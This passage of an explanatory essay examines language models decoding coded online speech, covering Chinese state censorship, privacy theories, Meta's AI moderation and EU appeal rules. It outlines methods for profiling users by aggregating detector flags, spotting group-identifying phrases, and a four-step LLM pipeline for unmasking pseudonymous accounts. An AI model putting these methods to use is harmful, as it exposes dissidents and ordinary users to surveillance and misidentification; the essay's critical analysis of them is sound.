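Surveillance has another advantage over moderation because it can combine many posts by the same writer. Adding up a detector's results across those posts can make them informative even if the detector is unreliable on single posts. Yaqiu Wang, a researcher on human rights in China, told Lawfare that real-name registration lets the government record what people do online and predict how much of a threat each person poses.

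Take the error rates that GPT-5.4 showed on English algospeak, where it caught about 77% of coded posts and wrongly flagged 10% of plain ones. The table compares a writer who never uses code with one who uses it in every tenth post:

| | Over 100 posts | Over 1,000 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected flags, no coded posts | 10 | 100 |
| Expected flags, one post in ten coded | 17 | 167 |
| Typical variation by chance (one standard deviation) | 3 | 10 |

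The two writers are hard to tell apart after 100 posts, because an innocent writer will sometimes get 17 flags by chance, but after 1,000 posts chance can hardly explain the difference between them.

The calculation assumes that errors are random, but they often aren't. Someone who sells river crabs will mention them every day, and the detector may make the same mistake every time. After 1,000 posts, he looks like a committed dissident. Adding up flags cancels out random errors but makes a repeated one look like strong evidence. How much such a mistake could harm him depends on what the state does next.

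A state can also flag people without reading their words. Law cites the digital security group InterSecLab, which analyzed leaked documents about surveillance technology that China exports. Those systems search network traffic for suspicious patterns and score users' behavior, and human analysts then review the alerts. Coded phrases don't protect people from software that reacts to whom they contact and when.

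### Why people still read the posts

Baidu's products provide some of the clearest evidence of how Chinese companies handle coded speech. Baidu sells other companies a Content Censoring Platform, which screens text, images, audio and video, and a Human–Machine Review Platform for cases that need a person. Its Ernie models analyze the language and images. According to Ryan and colleagues, the software screens material first and sorts it into queues, and people handle satire, coded speech and language that depends on context. Baidu has every reason to advertise what its AI can do, so its decision to leave coded speech to people suggests that the AI doesn't handle it reliably.

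Job advertisements from 2025 also sought reviewers with "political acumen" and a sense of what might become news. Many expected reviewers to improve the software by reporting its false positives and false negatives, along with new slang and coded political references. Once one reviewer has decoded a phrase, her colleagues may therefore not have to decode it again. Ryan and colleagues expect better AI to reduce the need for reviewers, but the Party keeps changing what it forbids, and a model can't learn a new prohibition before somebody announces or applies it.

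Reviewers also cost far less than a large model. The most common salary in the sample was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840), or $2.40 to $4.80 an hour for a 176-hour month. A large model would cost $30 to do the work an efficient censor does in an hour.

Few people could read 50 posts a minute all day, though, especially veiled ones. At ten posts a minute, the model costs $6 for an hour's worth of posts, and the difference is much smaller. A small model would cost even less. The sensible design is the one Baidu sells, in which cheap software checks most posts and people check the doubtful ones, but a coded post then reaches a person only if the software flags it as doubtful.

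Law adds that nobody knows whether AI has reduced what China spends on "stability maintenance", its term for public security. A Taiwanese institute put the total for 2019 at 1,331.7 billion yuan, more than the official military budget. That sum covers far more than censorship, so even large savings on reviewers would barely reduce it.

Repression may also leave the software with fewer clear examples of dissent to train on. Law explains that people who expect punishment censor themselves or write in code. Scholars call this the "authoritarian data problem." Posts from X or Facebook can fill only part of the gap because Chinese users write differently there, and Law cites simulations in which such data did not make up for the loss.

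The argument is strongest for classifiers that learn from labelled posts. But censorship also gives these classifiers some help, because a platform can keep the posts it deletes. The leaked Xiaohongshu documents describe moderators searching deleted posts for keywords. A language model needs fewer examples, since it can use a written policy and has learned about politics from other text. However, China's rules limit what a model can learn. Ryan and colleagues report that a 2025 national standard requires generative AI providers to exclude from training data any source with more than 5% "illegal or undesirable information". A chatbot that meets the standard may have learned too little about forbidden subjects to recognize allusions to them. A censor could avoid this problem by using a foreign model, as the makers of the monitoring tool that OpenAI exposed apparently did.

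Chinese law makes platforms responsible for what their users post, which encourages them to delete whatever looks doubtful. But a platform that removed every strange joke would lose users to one that didn't. Smaller companies can now buy moderation from Tencent, Baidu and specialist firms. These customers need to satisfy the regulator at the lowest price, and a tool that reliably catches known banned material may do that even if it misses most new allusions.

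## What decoding does to privacy

Parents, as well as governments, might want a coded post explained. danah boyd's essay *Social Steganography* (Connected Learning Alliance, 2010) describes a teenager called Carmen whose mother followed her on Facebook. Carmen wanted to mark a breakup with her boyfriend without alarming her mother, so she posted lyrics from "Always Look on the Bright Side of Life", a song from a Monty Python film. Her mother wrote that Carmen seemed happy. Her closest friends knew that the song comes when the film's characters are about to be killed, and they immediately contacted her to ask how she was.

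Today Carmen's mother could paste the lyrics into a chatbot and ask what they mean. The argument that this would cost Carmen some privacy has three premises:

1. People who post in code put their words where outsiders can see them, but rely on most outsiders not understanding.
2. A language model removes that protection cheaply, and for anyone who cares to use one.
3. People who post in code have good reason to want the protection.

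If these are all true, decoding takes away something the writer had reason to keep. Decoding could still be justified if someone else has a better reason to know.

### How far the argument holds

Carmen relied on her mother not understanding, and many dissidents and members of persecuted groups also rely on some readers not understanding them. But a creator who writes "unalive" is hiding the word only from moderation software. If the software decodes it, she may lose viewers or income, but nobody learns a secret. The privacy argument therefore doesn't apply to much of algospeak.

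Legal scholars call Carmen's kind of protection "obscurity". *The Case for Online Obscurity*, written by Hartzog and Stutzman around 2011, defines information as obscure if it lacks something people need to discover or understand it. The paper lists four such things: visibility to search engines, unrestricted access, a way to tell whom the information concerns, and a clear meaning. Coded speech removes the last of these, so it can work even when the reader knows who is speaking, as Carmen's mother did.

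The Monty Python film is famous, so Carmen's mother could learn about the scene from a language model. But the model would have no information about the breakup, and many people who quote the song are simply cheerful, so it could only flag the lyrics as possibly ironic. That might still worry her mother, which means a model can weaken Carmen's protection without decoding the post for certain.

Easy decoding matters most when the person looking is only mildly curious. According to Stanford CIS (2013), competent and determined searchers can always find obscure information, but great effort deters less committed ones. The police could already pay an informer to explain a dissident's jokes. An employer looking up a job applicant probably wouldn't have gone to that trouble, but might ask a chatbot.

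Hartzog argues in *On the Right to Obscurity* that people want this protection because it lets them express themselves without fear that everything they say could be used against them. This matters more to some people than to others. A dissident may fear prison, while Carmen wanted to avoid a fuss. A harasser also has a reason to hide what he means, but others don't have to respect that reason.

### Can public words be private?

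One could object that Carmen published the lyrics when she could have sent her friends a private message. On this view, anyone who posts a sentence where other people can see it accepts that they will try to interpret it, and a model does the same thing with more information.

American courts have often reasoned this way. Hartzog and Stutzman discuss *Moreno v. Hanford Sentinel* (2009), in which a woman sued a newspaper for printing an unflattering poem she had posted on MySpace about her hometown. The court held that she had no reasonable expectation of privacy because anyone with a computer could have read the poem. In another case, a New York court quoted commentators who called privacy on social networks "wishful thinking".

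Hartzog and Stutzman reply that information isn't simply public or private. They note that courts often respect passwords and encryption, even though hundreds of people may share a password and only five friends may understand a joke. They propose that courts place information on a scale of obscurity, partly by asking whether unintended readers were likely to understand it.

This reply offers less protection as decoding improves. If any reader can ask a chatbot to explain a coded post, the post is no longer obscure, and the writer's claim weakens just when she needs it. Hartzog and Stutzman also concede that clarity may matter less than the other three factors.

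The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity avoids this problem because it is based on whether information reaches people in an appropriate way, rather than on how hard it is to get. In an example from Bit by Bit's *Privacy*, many patients wouldn't mind if their doctor shared their health records with another doctor, but would object if the doctor sold them to a marketing company.

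Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* describes a flow of information by its sender, recipient, subject, type of information and "transmission principle", or the terms on which the information passes. Carmen is both sender and subject, her friends are the recipients, and the information is how she feels about the breakup. The transmission principle is roughly that people who know her well may work it out. If a chatbot decoded the message for her mother, her mother would become a recipient on different terms, whatever the chatbot cost.

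*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) uses the theory to argue that surveillance can violate privacy even in public places. That answers the claim that public words can never be private, but it doesn't settle whether a particular act of decoding is wrong, because people may disagree about the norms. Carmen and her mother probably disagree about what a mother is entitled to know. The norms may also change. If every app had a button that explained posts, people might come to expect their readers to use it.

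### When other people need to know

Some coded posts conceal things that outsiders urgently need to know. If a man on an incel forum writes that he is "going ER" tomorrow, he is announcing a mass murder, and the lives of his potential victims matter far more than his wish to be understood only by other incels. People who sexually exploit children also use code words to find each other, and their victims have an overwhelming interest in outsiders understanding those words.

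Decoding can also help other people speak. *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (2017), a survey study by the legal scholar Jon Penney, found that laws against cyberbullying may make women more willing to share content online. Software that recognized veiled harassment might have a similar effect, but the study didn't test this.

A system can't identify which coded posts conceal a threat without reading them. If one in 100,000 does, the system has to decode the other 99,999 to find it. Looking for the threat justifies reading those posts at most, not keeping the results or showing them to an employer. An operator could discard the results immediately, but the writers would have to trust it to do so.

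Decoding is much easier to justify when the target of a veiled threat asks a model to explain it. The sender chose to address him, so he is entitled to understand the message.

### Old posts become readable

People who write in code can judge only whether readers of their own time are likely to understand it. In 2012, Weibo deleted weeks-old posts after it had apparently worked out the disguised phrase they used. Someone with a copy of an archive could decode posts ten years later, using a model that didn't exist when people wrote them.

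Public codes tend to become easier to read as explanations accumulate. In tests by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on Korean words from 2020 than on those from 2026. Private allusions such as "last night's noise" may become harder to read over time if nobody recorded what happened.

People who learn that a filter recognizes their code can switch to a new code, but they can't take back posts that others have already copied. A joke that was safe when posted may be incriminating under a later government. In an interview summarized in Citizen Lab's *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship* (2026), Penney said that fear of a digital profile that follows people forever can have a "profound chill" on how they live.

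### A code word can identify a group's members

Someone who can't decode a phrase can still learn about the people who use it. Suppose a banned group has 1,000 members on a platform with a million users. If three in ten members and one in a thousand other users use a certain phrase, that is 300 members and 999 others. A person who uses the phrase therefore has a 23% chance of being a member, compared with 0.1% for a user chosen at random.

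If a second phrase had the same pattern and people chose the two independently, about 90 members and only one outsider would use both. In practice the choices aren't independent, because a journalist who reports on the group may well use both phrases. A program could still find such phrases by comparing the posts of a few known members with everyone else's, without learning what the phrases mean.

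A group's own invented words reveal the most about who is using them, and common phrases reveal much less. "Unalive" reveals little because millions of people use it, and "bike ride" reveals almost nothing. People outside the group may also be at risk. Penney's 2017 study found evidence that people hold back online when others in their social networks face legal action.

### From a post to a name

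Many people who write in code also use a pseudonym, but language models make pseudonyms less protective. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero et al., 2023) showed early on that models can infer personal attributes from what people write, and that anonymizing the text didn't protect the writers effectively. However, someone's likely occupation or city isn't enough on its own to identify them.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could identify anonymous users by name. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. They gave a summary of each user's posts to an AI agent that could search the web. It correctly identified 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person for 25. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

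For larger tests, they built a program that works in four steps:

1. A language model summarizes what each account reveals about its owner.
2. The program converts the summaries to vectors and finds the accounts most similar to the one it is trying to match.
3. A language model compares these candidates and picks the best match.
4. The program estimates how likely the match is to be right, and makes no guess if the estimate is too low.

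The table shows the share of people the program matched correctly when the researchers set it to be right in 99% of its guesses. The older method adapts one that researchers had used to identify people from their film ratings on Netflix.

| Matching task | Candidates | Language models | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account | about 89,000 | 45% | 0.1% |
| A Reddit user's comments before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | about 33% | almost none |
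| A Reddit user's comments in different film communities | 9,781 | 3% | none |

Lermen and colleagues conclude that pseudonyms no longer provide meaningful protection. That probably overstates the risk to careful writers. People who link to their LinkedIn profiles aren't trying to hide, and the two halves of one Reddit account probably resemble each other more than an ordinary account and a secret one would.

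The error rate is also uncertain when few of the people searched for have a match among the candidates. Lermen and colleagues report that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their method could identify at least 9% of the people with matches at 90% precision. In a million people, 100 would have a match and the method would identify nine of them. To keep its precision at 90%, it could wrongly identify only one of the other 999,900. The researchers tested 5,000 people with no match, which is too few to measure such a low error rate.

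The research didn't cover coded speech, but its results suggest why decoding it matters. In the film test, at 90% precision, the program identified 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets of comments, and 48% of those who had mentioned at least ten. Decoding a post can likewise add a fact about its writer, such as a place she visited or a protest she attended. If the identification is right but the decoding is wrong, she can be blamed for something she never said.

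### Do people speak less when they expect monitoring?

People may respond to surveillance by avoiding a subject altogether, which researchers call a chilling effect. Penney (2016) looked for one on Wikipedia after June 2013, when news organizations revealed the extent of online surveillance by the US National Security Agency. He tracked 48 articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as "dirty bomb", for 32 months. Their average monthly views fell 19%, from about 2.78 million before the revelations to 2.25 million afterward.

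After allowing for existing trends, Penney estimated an immediate drop of more than 30% in views. The estimate was just under 25% without the article on Hamas, whose readership rose sharply during two conflicts in Gaza. Views of the remaining articles had been rising before June 2013 and fell month by month afterward.

The news reached everyone at once, so Penney had no unaffected group to compare with, although he checked the results against other Wikipedia articles. He also measured reading rather than speaking.

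Newer experiments can show cause and effect more clearly, but they find small effects. *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 827 Swiss internet users were sent 19 news articles over six weeks. Some of each person's articles, chosen at random, drew attention to the collection of personal data. After reading one of these, people's comfort with sharing an opinion online was 0.17 points lower on a five-point scale. They were also less comfortable searching for sensitive information or disclosing it. But people who received more of these articles were no less comfortable sharing opinions than those who received fewer.

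Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, ran a survey experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan, where speaking carries more risk. He reminded some of them that the government could access information about their online activity. This raised the share who declined to answer politically sensitive questions by about three percentage points, and by about six points among people who followed foreign media. People mainly avoided the question about joining protests. The reminder made no difference to a harmless question about working hours.

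These experiments may understate the effect of real surveillance, because a paragraph of text is a mild warning compared with the arrest of a friend. But people don't always fall silent, even under a severe law. Festic and colleagues cite a survey in Hong Kong that found no direct effect on political expression on Facebook after the national security law came into force. Opponents of the government were more afraid of the law, managed their privacy more carefully and were more politically active.

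None of these studies examined what happens when people learn that software can read their codes. Code gives a nervous writer an option between speaking plainly and staying silent. If she stops trusting it, she might say nothing, speak plainly or move the conversation somewhere private. An experiment could test this by telling some participants that a model will decode their posts and then seeing what they write.

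### Encrypted channels

Encryption protects a message much better than coded speech does, even from a reader who knows the writer well. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but said in a joint statement that these weren't "an immediate threat to the public".

Governments can try to get around encryption. In 2019, Kazakhstan forced people to install a certificate that could decrypt traffic passing through the country's largest internet provider, though it was active for only about three weeks. Encryption also affects what people say only if they believe it protects them. Karpa assured some participants that encryption would keep their answers confidential, but they were no more willing to answer than the other participants.

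Encryption also can't replace coded speech for someone who wants to reach strangers. The people who wrote "Niaokan" on Weibo were telling anyone who saw their posts that something was happening in Wukan. Messages in an encrypted group reach only its members, and each new member could be an informer.

Even Carmen would have lost something by using a private message, because she would have had to choose which friends to tell and then announce that she was unhappy. She left it to her friends to notice by posting the lyrics.

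## Whether AI moderation of coded speech can be legitimate

A platform that decodes a post can also remove it or close the writer's account. If the writer thinks the software misread her, she has to appeal to a company that may not answer. The question of legitimacy is whether she ought to accept the company's decision.

Legitimacy is a justified claim to have one's decisions accepted, even by people who disagree with them. Accuracy alone doesn't make moderation legitimate. Weibo's censors apparently worked out in 2012 that a phrase with one altered character meant "Celestial Empire", but being right gave nobody a reason to accept the deletions. A court can make a mistake and still be legitimate if it heard both sides and allows an appeal. Public approval isn't enough either, because a majority may be glad to see a minority silenced.

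### Easy and hard cases

Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, argues that research on language models as moderators focuses too much on accuracy. A platform has to justify its power over what people may say, and high accuracy can't do that where people disagree about the right answer. He points out that justices dissented in 26 of the 43 free speech cases the US Supreme Court decided in twenty years, and that seven of the 43 were decided by a single vote.

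Huang therefore applies different standards to easy and hard cases. An easy case has a clear answer, and users can expect the platform to decide it correctly, quickly and openly. A case is hard if the facts are unclear, the rule is vague, several rules conflict, or applying a rule literally would defeat its purpose. The platform then owes users a reasoned explanation and a chance to take part, such as by appealing. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), a study of how people report illegal posts, sorts German legal cases similarly and counts public incitement to crime among the hard ones.

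Coded speech is often hard to judge because the moderator needs to know who wrote it and for whom. In one of Huang's examples, a moderator has to decide whether "William is such a Cheesehead" is derogatory. An American may take it as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch reader may recognize a slur from the Second World War.

Huang thinks language models can help most by separating hard cases from easy ones, gathering context for human reviewers and drafting explanations. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) divides the work the same way, with people deciding the hard cases. But if the model misses the code in a post, it mistakes a hard case for an easy one and passes the post as harmless, without human review.

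Models also have trouble with cases that people disagree about. *The Gray Area* (2026) tested six language models by giving them a Reddit community's rules and a comment, and asking whether to approve or remove the comment. The models matched the moderators' final decisions less well when the moderators had disagreed with each other. Even on undisputed human decisions, Llama 70B had an F1 score of only 0.61.

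### What users accept

Researchers can measure whether people accept a decision-maker's authority, but not whether they should. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) surveyed 93 American Facebook users. Each participant saw four posts from a set chosen to divide opinion, each with a randomly chosen decision to remove it or leave it up. The researchers also varied who had supposedly made the decision: a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of Facebook users. Participants answered five questions about each decision-maker, on topics such as trust and fairness, and the answers added up to a score with a 20-point range.

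Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 points higher than juries. Agreement with the outcome mattered much more, with participants who fully agreed with a decision giving scores about 7.4 points higher than those who fully disagreed. When participants compared the four moderation processes directly, 51% called the algorithm the most impartial, but 34% called it the least trustworthy.

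The survey was small and predates the widespread use of language models as moderators, but it suggests that people who don't know a code will probably disagree with a platform's decision to remove a coded post, because the post looks harmless to them. Even a correct removal can therefore look like an abuse of power unless the platform explains what the post meant.

### When coded posts are rare

Suppose 1% of 100,000 posts are coded. A detector with GPT-5.4's error rates on English algospeak would flag 770 of the 1,000 coded posts and 9,900 (10%) of the 99,000 plain ones, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct. Even a correct flag shows only that a post is coded, and many coded posts are harmless. If one in five coded posts breaks a rule, and the detector catches those as often as the others, only 154 of the flagged coded posts would break a rule, or 1.4% of all 10,670 flags.

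Human review would catch most of these errors, but most of the remaining removals could still be mistakes. If reviewers upheld 90% of the flags on posts that break a rule and 5% of the flags on other posts, they would remove about 139 posts correctly and 526 wrongly, an error rate of roughly four in five.

A platform can reduce false positives by acting only when the model is very confident, but it will then miss more coded posts. To still catch 770 coded posts at 91% precision, the detector in the example could wrongly flag only about 76 plain posts, or 0.08% of them.

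Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives roughly that precision, about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of June 2026. By Meta's own standards, about one action in eleven on Facebook and one in twelve on Instagram was a mistake. These averages cover everything Meta acts against, from nudity to terrorism, so they don't show how often it is right about coded posts.

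Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* puts the company's wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people posted in a quarter. People posted hundreds of billions of items, and 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million, so Meta could still have wrongly removed a very large number of them.

### Language models at Meta

In May 2025, Meta said that language models were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas. The statement, quoted in WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, added that Meta was also using the models to clear posts when it was "highly confident" that they broke no rule. This left reviewers more time for doubtful posts, but a model might also clear a well-disguised post with high confidence.

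In March 2026, Meta announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools use large language models. Meta says they can adapt to code words, emoji meanings and slang that change quickly or vary by region. In early tests, they caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta didn't say how much of that solicitation was coded.

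Meta has moved quickly to use AI for content review. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, cites a Financial Times report that AI was handling half of Meta's content review tasks in June and that the company wanted to reach 90% by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which draws on the same newspaper, says the 90% target applies only to some types of content.

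Meta and some of its employees disagree about how well its AI moderation works. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarizes interviews that the Guardian published in November. Employees said that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and often remove posts they shouldn't. They also said users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations.

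Both accounts could be true, because an average can improve while results get worse in some languages or for some kinds of post. The 13% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many mistakes human reviewers made. If they were wrong about 100 posts, the AI would be wrong about 87, but the figure doesn't show whether those 87 are mostly satire, slang or something else.

The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) is more cautious than Meta about code words. The Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, lists coded language, sarcasm and humor among the things language models handle poorly. It has had confidential access to Meta's new system, but it describes this as a well-known weakness of language models in general, not as something it found in that system. In October it was still asking the public how companies should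 test and audit such systems.

Meta says it will deploy each system once it consistently outperforms current methods. By Huang's standards, that test may be enough for easy cases, but in hard cases users also need to know the platform's reasons and have a real chance to challenge the decision.

### The case for decoding

The targets of coded abuse have a strong claim to protection. When users of the social network Gab wrote "Wakanda" in place of a racial slur, the people they were insulting were no better off. A rule that covers only the slur doesn't protect them from this kind of abuse.

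Coded speech can also hide crimes. MediaPost's *Meta: We're Using AI To Fight Child Sex Abuse Ads* (2026) reports that Meta has trained a language model to detect ads that look harmless but are strongly suspected of secretly directing people to illegal content. Advertisers have no legitimate interest in hiding that purpose.

Some evidence suggests that models can judge harm in addition to detecting code. In Agarwal and Falade's study of Reddit climate discussions, a language model's ratings of harm agreed substantially with expert consensus (kappa = 0.73, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). However, Agarwal and Falade also concluded that some coded harm requires people who know the subject.

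Better decoding could also help people who write in code only because cruder software misclassifies their posts. For *The other side of content moderation*, Pase interviewed Evie Plumb, a sex educator who lost her TikTok account after the platform repeatedly flagged her videos. She had responded to the flags by saying "seggs" instead of "sex", though she says such disguises make videos harder to follow for people with learning disabilities. Platforms would have less reason to flag either word if their models could tell sex education from pornography. The same applies to survivors of sexual assault who disguise the word "assault" to talk about what happened to them.

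Whether these people benefit depends on what the platform wants. If it restricts sex education because advertisers dislike the subject, a better model will find more sex education to restrict. Meta credits language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from about 0.10% to 0.07% in the first half of 2026, but hasn't said whether it removed any educational posts in the process. A model might also treat the disguise as evidence that a post breaks the rules. A platform that wants Plumb to speak plainly has to judge "seggs" as if she had said "sex", and leave the post up whichever word she uses.

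Decoding an abusive post doesn't help the people it targets if the platform leaves it up. CyberWell (2026), a group that monitors antisemitism online, complained to the Oversight Board about inconsistent enforcement against popular accounts that repeatedly spread hateful content.

### The case against decoding

A platform that acts on a decoded meaning punishes people for something they didn't literally write. To some extent it has to, because recognizing a veiled threat requires inferring its meaning, and harassers could easily get around a platform that considered only literal wording. But the inference may be wrong, and then the writer can only insist that she meant what she wrote. A guilty writer would say the same, so the platform has to find another way to tell them apart.

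Mistakes may also fall mainly on certain groups. Huang writes that even an accuracy of 99.99% would be worrying if most of the remaining errors affected LGBTQ people or racial minorities. Reclaimed slurs are a common source of such errors. Members of a group may use an insulting word for themselves with affection or pride, but *Algorithmic content moderation* (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, 2020) points out that moderators usually can't tell whether the writer belongs to the group. The paper also reports that the toxicity classifier Perspective once rated the word "Arabs" as 63% toxic and "I love führer" as only 3%.

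Software that looks for coded speech is at particular risk of wrongly flagging dialect, because both can involve unusual spellings and familiar words with unfamiliar meanings. An average error rate can hide this problem. Suppose that speakers of one dialect wrote 9,900 of the 99,000 plain posts in the earlier example, and that the detector wrongly flagged 28% of those posts and 8% of the rest. The overall error rate would still be 10%, but the dialect speakers would receive 28% of the wrongful flags while writing only 10% of the plain posts.

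Those numbers are invented. A language model may handle dialect better than an older classifier because it can use more context, but models that read disguised Chinese also produced more false positives when the characters looked unusual. A platform could check how well its own model handles dialect by measuring errors separately for different groups of users.

Measuring a classifier's errors can't show whether the rule it enforces is fair. Gorwa and colleagues argue that even a perfectly accurate classifier would affect groups unequally, because somebody has to choose which definition of offense it applies. Facebook once wrote its hate speech rules to treat all racial groups alike, but the rules didn't protect subgroups such as Black children, and more accurate software would have enforced those rules more thoroughly.

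Weak enforcement protects people from an unjust rule. In 2011, Weibo users could go on mentioning the protests in Wukan for a time by writing "Niaokan". Software that recognized the substitute would have let the censors enforce an unjust rule more completely. Supporters of decoding can reply that the platform should fix the rule, but until it does, decoding weakens people's protection from it. Decoding therefore makes it more important that the rule is just.

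Gorwa and colleagues also worry that people will stop arguing about the rules if automated moderation works smoothly. Facebook could boast of removing 99.6% of terrorist propaganda before anyone reported it, but that figure doesn't settle who counts as a terrorist. The problem is worse with coded posts, because outsiders may not realize that a removed post was political.

### One disputed post

People who want to make moderation legitimate usually call for published rules, notice of decisions, reasons for them, an appeal and human review. An invented example shows how much these would help. A woman who does bookkeeping for small businesses after her day job posts, "New in town and taking on clients. I'm an accountant, evenings only. Message me for rates." The platform forbids offers of sex for money, and it removes the post because its language model treats "accountant" as code for a sex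 worker.

Published rules don't much help a user who already knows about the ban on selling sex and has no intention of breaking it. Article 14 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain their restrictions in clear, plain language and to describe their moderation tools, including algorithms and human review. It doesn't require a list of code words, which would soon be out of date and would help people evade the rules.

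A platform couldn't publish everything its model relies on either. In *Bending the Rules*, Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026) argue that language models in effect generate "rules by the millions", vast networks of tiny rules that escape ordinary oversight. For example, a model might treat "accountant" as suspicious when it appears with "evenings" and "rates", even though nobody wrote that rule and so nobody could have approved it.

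With notice, she at least knows that the platform has acted. Article 17 requires a platform to provide a statement of reasons when it removes a post or shows it to fewer people. So, with a few exceptions such as deceptive bulk advertising, a platform can't legally shadow ban someone in the EU.

If the notice says only that she broke the rule on sexual solicitation, she will be baffled. Article 17 requires the platform to give the facts it relied on, explain why the post breaks the rule, and disclose any use of automated tools. The explanation has to be specific enough for her to challenge the decision effectively. The article has no specific provision on decoded meanings, but when a post is innocent on its face, the meaning the model inferred is the main reason for the removal. It is hard to see how a notice could meet these requirements without stating that meaning.

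Platforms may object that this would show people who really are selling sex which codes no longer work, though they would often learn that from the removal anyway, as TikTok creators did by trial and error. The platform can also say how it interpreted the post without listing the words it relied on. If the notice reads "We understood this post as an offer of sex for money," the bookkeeper knows what she has to answer, while an evader still has to guess which words gave her away.

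The reason given for flagging a post also has to be the real one. GPT-5.4 often detected coded posts but marked the wrong words in them, and a model may give a plausible explanation that has little to do with why it flagged the post. Huang adds that an explanation justifies a hard decision only if it addresses the facts, the rule and the context. A notice that only names the policy doesn't address any of these.

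An appeal lets the bookkeeper provide information the model lacked, such as her professional registration or website address. It is of little use if the platform sends it back to the same model, which will probably repeat its mistake. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) recommends against sending appeals back to the model that made the original decision.

Meta said in March 2026 that people would keep a key role in appeals when it disables an account. But in July, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that users who had lost accounts by mistake could often appeal only through more AI. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires all but small platforms to offer a free complaints system. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform can't leave them to automated tools alone. However, a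 reviewer who approves hundreds of the model's decisions an hour provides very little supervision.

The reviewer also has to be able to understand the post. Professional moderators recognized the risk in teenage slang only 38% of the time, and someone who has never heard of the code can't judge whether the model was right to detect it. But a reviewer who sees the model's interpretation first may struggle to see an innocent meaning in the post. The platform could have her read the post first, write down what she thinks it means, and then compare that with the model's interpretation.

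If the reviewer still isn't sure, the platform has to decide which mistake it would rather risk. If it leaves this post up, it might allow one ad for sex. If it removes the post, an honest bookkeeper might lose her customers. Leaving it up seems better, since the platform can still act if clearer evidence appears. When a post might threaten someone's life, it may be right to remove it with less certainty and restore it later if the reviewer misread it.

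All of these safeguards could work perfectly while the rule being enforced is bad. Suppose a government publishes a ban on any mention of a protest. A platform decodes a post about the protest, tells the writer exactly what it understood her to mean, and lets her appeal to a patient, well-informed official. He correctly finds that she was referring to the protest and upholds the removal. She still has no good reason to accept the decision, even though the hearing was fair.
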